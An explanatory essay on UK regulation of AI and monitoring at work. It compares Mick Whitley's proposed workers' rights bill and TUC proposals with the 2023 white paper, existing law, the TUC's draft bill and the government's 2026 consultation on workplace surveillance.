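There is some evidence of harm. The GMB union told the committee that 32% of about 1,500 members who answered a survey felt that surveillance at work was damaging their mental health. The figure was close to 50% among those who knew they were subject to algorithmic processes. This doesn't prove that the algorithms were to blame, because algorithms are common in warehouses and call centres, where the work may be stressful anyway. The government also associates excessive monitoring with lower motivation, higher staff turnover and more conflict at work, so it can harm employers too.

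The government lists benefits that Whitley left out. Monitoring can help employers track performance more consistently, identify who needs training, cut costs, comply with regulations, and detect misconduct or security problems. It can also warn of hazardous conditions and unsafe practices. Workers sometimes benefit directly. A representative of the Communication Workers Union told the TUC about using data from drivers' handheld devices to prove that the drivers could not finish their rounds in the time allowed. Another union representative said that vehicle tracking could provide independent evidence for a driver after an accident.

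Monitoring a vehicle can therefore have benefits and drawbacks for both sides. *Case study Ricoh*, from the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, describes how the company fitted its vehicles with technology that recorded speed, harsh acceleration, faults and fuel use. The technology improved safety and efficiency, and drivers no longer had to calculate their mileage each week. Ricoh had told the drivers beforehand. Once the system was running, some of them asked through a worker forum who could see the data it collected in their private time.

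## The proposed rights and the contrast with the government's white paper

Whitley wanted workers to have rights they could enforce against an employer, which is roughly what he meant by a "people-focused and rights-based approach". According to Hansard, he turned his three principles (no discrimination, a say in big decisions and an understanding of how employers use workers' data) into a list of legal changes. Most came from the TUC's 2021 manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, some almost word for word. He had brought copies of the manifesto to the April debate.

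### What the bill would have required

The bill would have set stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. The Secretary of State would have had to publish guidance on what counted as high-risk in each sector, with "full input from trade unions and civil society". Whitley did not mention input from employers. The TUC had proposed the same arrangement, and wanted the definition to be as broad as possible without inhibiting harmless uses. Software that chooses whom to dismiss would surely have counted as high-risk and software that books meeting rooms would not, but many programs, such as those that allocate shifts, fall between the two. Until the guidance came out, employers would not have known which of their systems the stricter rules covered.

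Whitley's proposal would have required employers to hold meaningful consultations with both staff and unions before introducing any AI, however low the risk. The TUC had asked only for a duty to consult unions about high-risk systems. Including employees matters because most British workers do not belong to a union, but dropping the high-risk condition would have meant consulting staff about a translation tool or a spam filter. Whitley did not say how long a consultation should last, or suggest that workers could veto a system they disliked.

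Four provisions dealt with unfair decisions, and all were in the manifesto:

- The Data Protection Act 2018 would state that discriminatory data processing is always unlawful.
- Workers could go to an employment tribunal if they suffered because their employer had processed inaccurate data about them.
- In discrimination claims that challenged a decision made by AI, the burden of proof would be reversed.
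- Employers would have to include an equality audit in their data protection impact assessments, which set out the risks of using personal data and how to reduce them, and publish the results.

The change to the burden of proof would probably have made the most difference. Under the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must establish facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination before the employer has to disprove it. A rejected applicant who has never seen how the software scores people may be unable to do this. Whitley's version would apparently have required the employer to disprove discrimination from the start. That could be hard on a company that had bought the software and did not understand it either. The TUC proposed to address this by making everyone involved in supplying and using a system liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, but Whitley did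 not include this in his list.

He also proposed a right to human review of high-risk decisions made by AI, and a right to human contact while an employer was making such a decision. A worker facing dismissal could therefore have talked to someone before the decision and asked a person to review it afterwards.

The last two measures concerned private life. Workers would have had a right to disconnect, which the TUC described as "communication-free" time. The government would also have had to issue statutory guidance on how data protection law and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, apply at work. The TUC argued in *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)* that employers would not fully understand their obligations without such guidance, and that no British law gave workers a positive right to enforce boundaries around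 communication in their own time.

The provisions Whitley listed did least to support his third principle, the right to understand how employers use data. The TUC had wanted workers to be able to ask for a personal explanation of a high-risk system, and employers to keep a register of the systems they used, but Whitley mentioned neither. A driver might learn from a published impact assessment that the company scores braking, but not why she got a low score last week. Whitley said he was highlighting only "some" of the key provisions, so the bill might have gone further.

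### What the white paper proposed

The government had published its own plan, the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, seven weeks before the speech. It set out five principles for AI in every sector. Systems should be safe, secure and reliable. It should be clear when and how organisations use them, and possible to explain what they do. They should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for them, and people should have a way to contest harmful decisions and get redress.

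Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply the principles in their own fields. Ministers decided not to give the principles legal force at first, because "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. They expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without one.

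The white paper's principles of fairness and transparency are close to two of Whitley's, and his right to human review rests on the same idea as its principle of contestability. Both plans focused on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. But none of the white paper's five principles gave workers a say in whether their employer adopted an AI system. The duty it envisaged introducing later would have applied to regulators, so a worker could not have taken an employer to a tribunal for ignoring a principle.

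Whitley drew this contrast in the April debate, not in the May speech. Parallel Parliament records him saying that the white paper took a "light-touch approach" and "effectively leaves the market to regulate itself". He objected that ministers were relying on "underfunded and overstretched regulators", naming the ICO (the data protection regulator) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. He also compared the plan unfavourably with the European Union's AI Act and measures California was preparing, including legal limits on automated decisions at work.

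Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* quotes similar criticism from the TUC's Kate Bell, who called the white paper "dismal" and said the government had not given regulators the resources they needed. The point about resources was the stronger part of the case, since the whole plan depended on regulators. The remark about the market went too far, because employers still had to obey existing law. The foreign comparisons were not quite fair yet either, because the EU was still negotiating its act and Whitley himself said that California was only "preparing" its measures.

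### Whether existing law was enough

Kevin Hollinrake replied in April that workers already had legal protection. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that the Equality Act prohibited discrimination by an algorithm as it did any other discrimination, and that data protection law covered the use of personal data. Employees with two years' service could also claim unfair dismissal, including where an algorithmic process had breached their privacy or data rights.

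Hollinrake was largely right about discrimination. If an Amazon-style recruitment tool marked down women in Britain, the employer could already be liable. Data protection law also requires processing to be lawful, so Whitley's statement that discriminatory processing is always unlawful would have clarified the law more than changed it. But Hollinrake did not address how hard it is to prove a claim, which was why Whitley proposed changes to the burden of proof and published audits.

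Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, already restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and gave people a right to human intervention in many cases. It did not help a worker whose manager made the decision after considering a misleading score. Whitley's proposed right to human review of "decisions that have been made by AI" might not have helped that worker either. The TUC's wording was broader and covered all high-risk decisions in the workplace.

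Unfair dismissal law did not protect anyone with less than two years' service, or workers who are not legally employees, such as many delivery riders. It also did not help people who kept their jobs but lost shifts because of a data error. The tribunal claim for inaccurate data would have filled some of this gap. Hollinrake pointed out that the ICO could fine companies up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover, but a fine does not compensate the worker.

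Hollinrake named no law requiring employers to consult staff before introducing AI or giving staff a right to disconnect. Whitley's bill would have introduced both. Hollinrake thought the best help for workers was a strong jobs market in which employers had to compete for them. That gives some protection to people who can easily leave, but it depends on jobs staying plentiful, which Whitley doubted.

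### The TUC's fuller bill

The TUC's draft bill of April 2024, Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, settled many questions that Whitley had left open. It defined a decision as high-risk if the decision could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker. A schedule listed decisions that would count as high-risk unless the employer proved otherwise. The definition included decisions "taken or supported by" AI, so an employer could not avoid the rules by having a manager sign off the result.

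Before using AI for such decisions, an employer would have to assess the risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights, and consult staff directly. It would also have to start consulting unions at least a month beforehand and consult them again every 12 months. The draft included the register and the personal explanations missing from Whitley's list. It would have banned emotion recognition in high-risk decisions where this could harm a worker or applicant, which might have helped the disabled applicants Whitley had described.

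Allen and Masters kept the reversed burden of proof but gave employers a defence. An employer that had not created or modified the system could avoid liability by showing that it had thoroughly audited the system for discrimination before using it. The bill would also have let ministers exempt very small businesses. An advisory committee that included the industry body techUK, unions and MPs from several parties helped with the draft, though the TUC said that the policy was its own. Parliament has not passed the bill.

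### What changed in the law

The law on solely automated decisions has become more permissive. Hollinrake told MPs in April 2023 that a data protection bill would turn Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards. Bell described that bill as "watering down important protections". The bill did not pass before the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made much the same change.

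Employers can now use software alone to make more kinds of significant decisions, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and challenge the outcome. The UK government says these safeguards could apply to dismissal, promotion, shift allocation and performance assessment. So workers have a right similar to the human review Whitley proposed, but only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

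The right to disconnect has made less progress. Whitley said Labour's front bench supported it, and before the 2024 election Labour promised a "right to switch off". The Employment Rights Act 2025, the new government's main employment law, does not include one, and neither do the later proposals on workplace monitoring.

### The 2026 options

Labour had also promised that, "at a minimum", employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technologies. In September 2025 the minister Lord Leong said the government was committed to this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the plans are not part of the Employment Rights Act.

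By the time the UK government opened its consultation on 8 July 2026, the promise had become one of three options. The government expressed no preference between them and said that doing nothing was also "a legitimate outcome".

Option A is a statutory code of practice with accompanying guidance. The code would tell employers to explain why they were monitoring people, involve workers, and let them question decisions. Workers could not bring a claim solely because an employer broke the code. But if a worker won a relevant case on other grounds and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could increase the compensation by up to 25%.

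Option B is a legal duty to consult and negotiate before introducing monitoring technology, and possibly before significantly changing it. Employers would have to seek agreement but could go ahead without it, as they can after consulting on collective redundancies. Tribunals would enforce the duty, perhaps by awarding workers money rather than stopping the technology. Option C is guidance with no legal force. It would be the quickest to update, but the government accepts that it might not influence the employers who most need to change.

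Option B is the closest to Whitley's duty to consult, and it is stronger in one respect, because employers would have to negotiate as well as listen. It would also cover simple monitoring tools that do not use AI, which were behind many of the complaints in the TUC's research. But it would not cover a chatbot that a company brought in to answer customers' questions and did not use to monitor staff. Whitley's duty would have covered that chatbot, which could threaten workers' jobs, the danger he began his case with.

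Much of option B is still undecided. The government asked whether the duty should cover all monitoring or only high-risk systems, and whether a request from staff should trigger it. It also raised the possibility of requiring agreement in certain high-risk cases. The duty would be easiest to apply to employees. Drivers and couriers who work through apps are often among the most closely monitored, but they usually aren't employees and may have no union or elected representatives to consult.

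### A dismissal over keystrokes

The government's example of how a code might work involves keystroke logging. Suppose an employer installs software that counts keystrokes but doesn't explain how it will use the figures. A manager later dismisses an employee for a low count, although the employee spends much of the day on the phone.

Under 2023 law, she could claim unfair dismissal if she had worked there for two years, and the tribunal would consider whether the employer had acted reasonably. With less service she would need another ground, such as discrimination if a disability slowed her typing. She could complain to the ICO that the employer had not told her properly about the monitoring, but the ICO could not award her compensation.

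Whitley's bill might have done little for her. A program that only counts keystrokes is probably not AI, in which case the employer would not have had to consult anyone about it. The claim for inaccurate data might also have failed, because the count was correct and the mistake was to treat it as a measure of her work. She would have had a better case if the software had used AI to score her productivity. The employer would then have had to consult staff first, and she could have asked for human review if the AI had made the decision.

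The code proposed in 2026 would apply whether or not the software used AI. She would still have to win an existing type of claim to get anything, although the qualifying period for unfair dismissal falls to six months in January 2027. If the tribunal awarded her £10,000 and found that the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code, it could raise the award to as much as £12,500. An extra £2,500 is unlikely to deter a large company on its own, so the code's effect would depend mostly on employers choosing to follow it.

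Option B would apply earlier, requiring the employer to discuss the software before installing it. Someone might then have pointed out that phone calls do not produce keystrokes, but the employer could still have gone ahead.

### Unions, employers and the decision still to come

The TUC responded on 28 September 2026, two days before the consultation closed. It welcomed the consultation but began by quoting Labour's promise of consultation and negotiation "at a minimum", which neither a code nor guidance would meet. It argued that employers were introducing monitoring without the negotiation needed to make it fair and effective. It cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey was large, but it covered one union and is now six years old.

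The Communication Workers Union (CWU) also responded, giving examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial firms. The CWU (2026) argued that monitoring damaged its members' health and increased sickness absence, at significant cost to employers.

Retailers were wary of a new duty. The BRC's *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, a notice to members of the British Retail Consortium, described option B as the "most burdensome" for employers and said it was unclear when they would have to consult, because monitoring tools change quickly. The objection is reasonable, since employers often introduce such tools through pilots and software updates, and it is hard to say which update should start a negotiation. The government raised the same problem and worried that small firms without personnel departments would struggle with the process.

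A narrower trigger could deal with some of this, for example by requiring consultation only when an employer starts using monitoring data to decide pay, discipline or dismissal. The BRC acknowledged that guidance would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change. It also said the government had originally planned to present the code as its lead proposal.

The government has yet to announce a decision. On 3 December 2026, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) described the matter as still under consideration, amid growing fears that employers were too ready to mine workers' personal information. A code would need Parliament's approval, and a duty to consult would need a new act.
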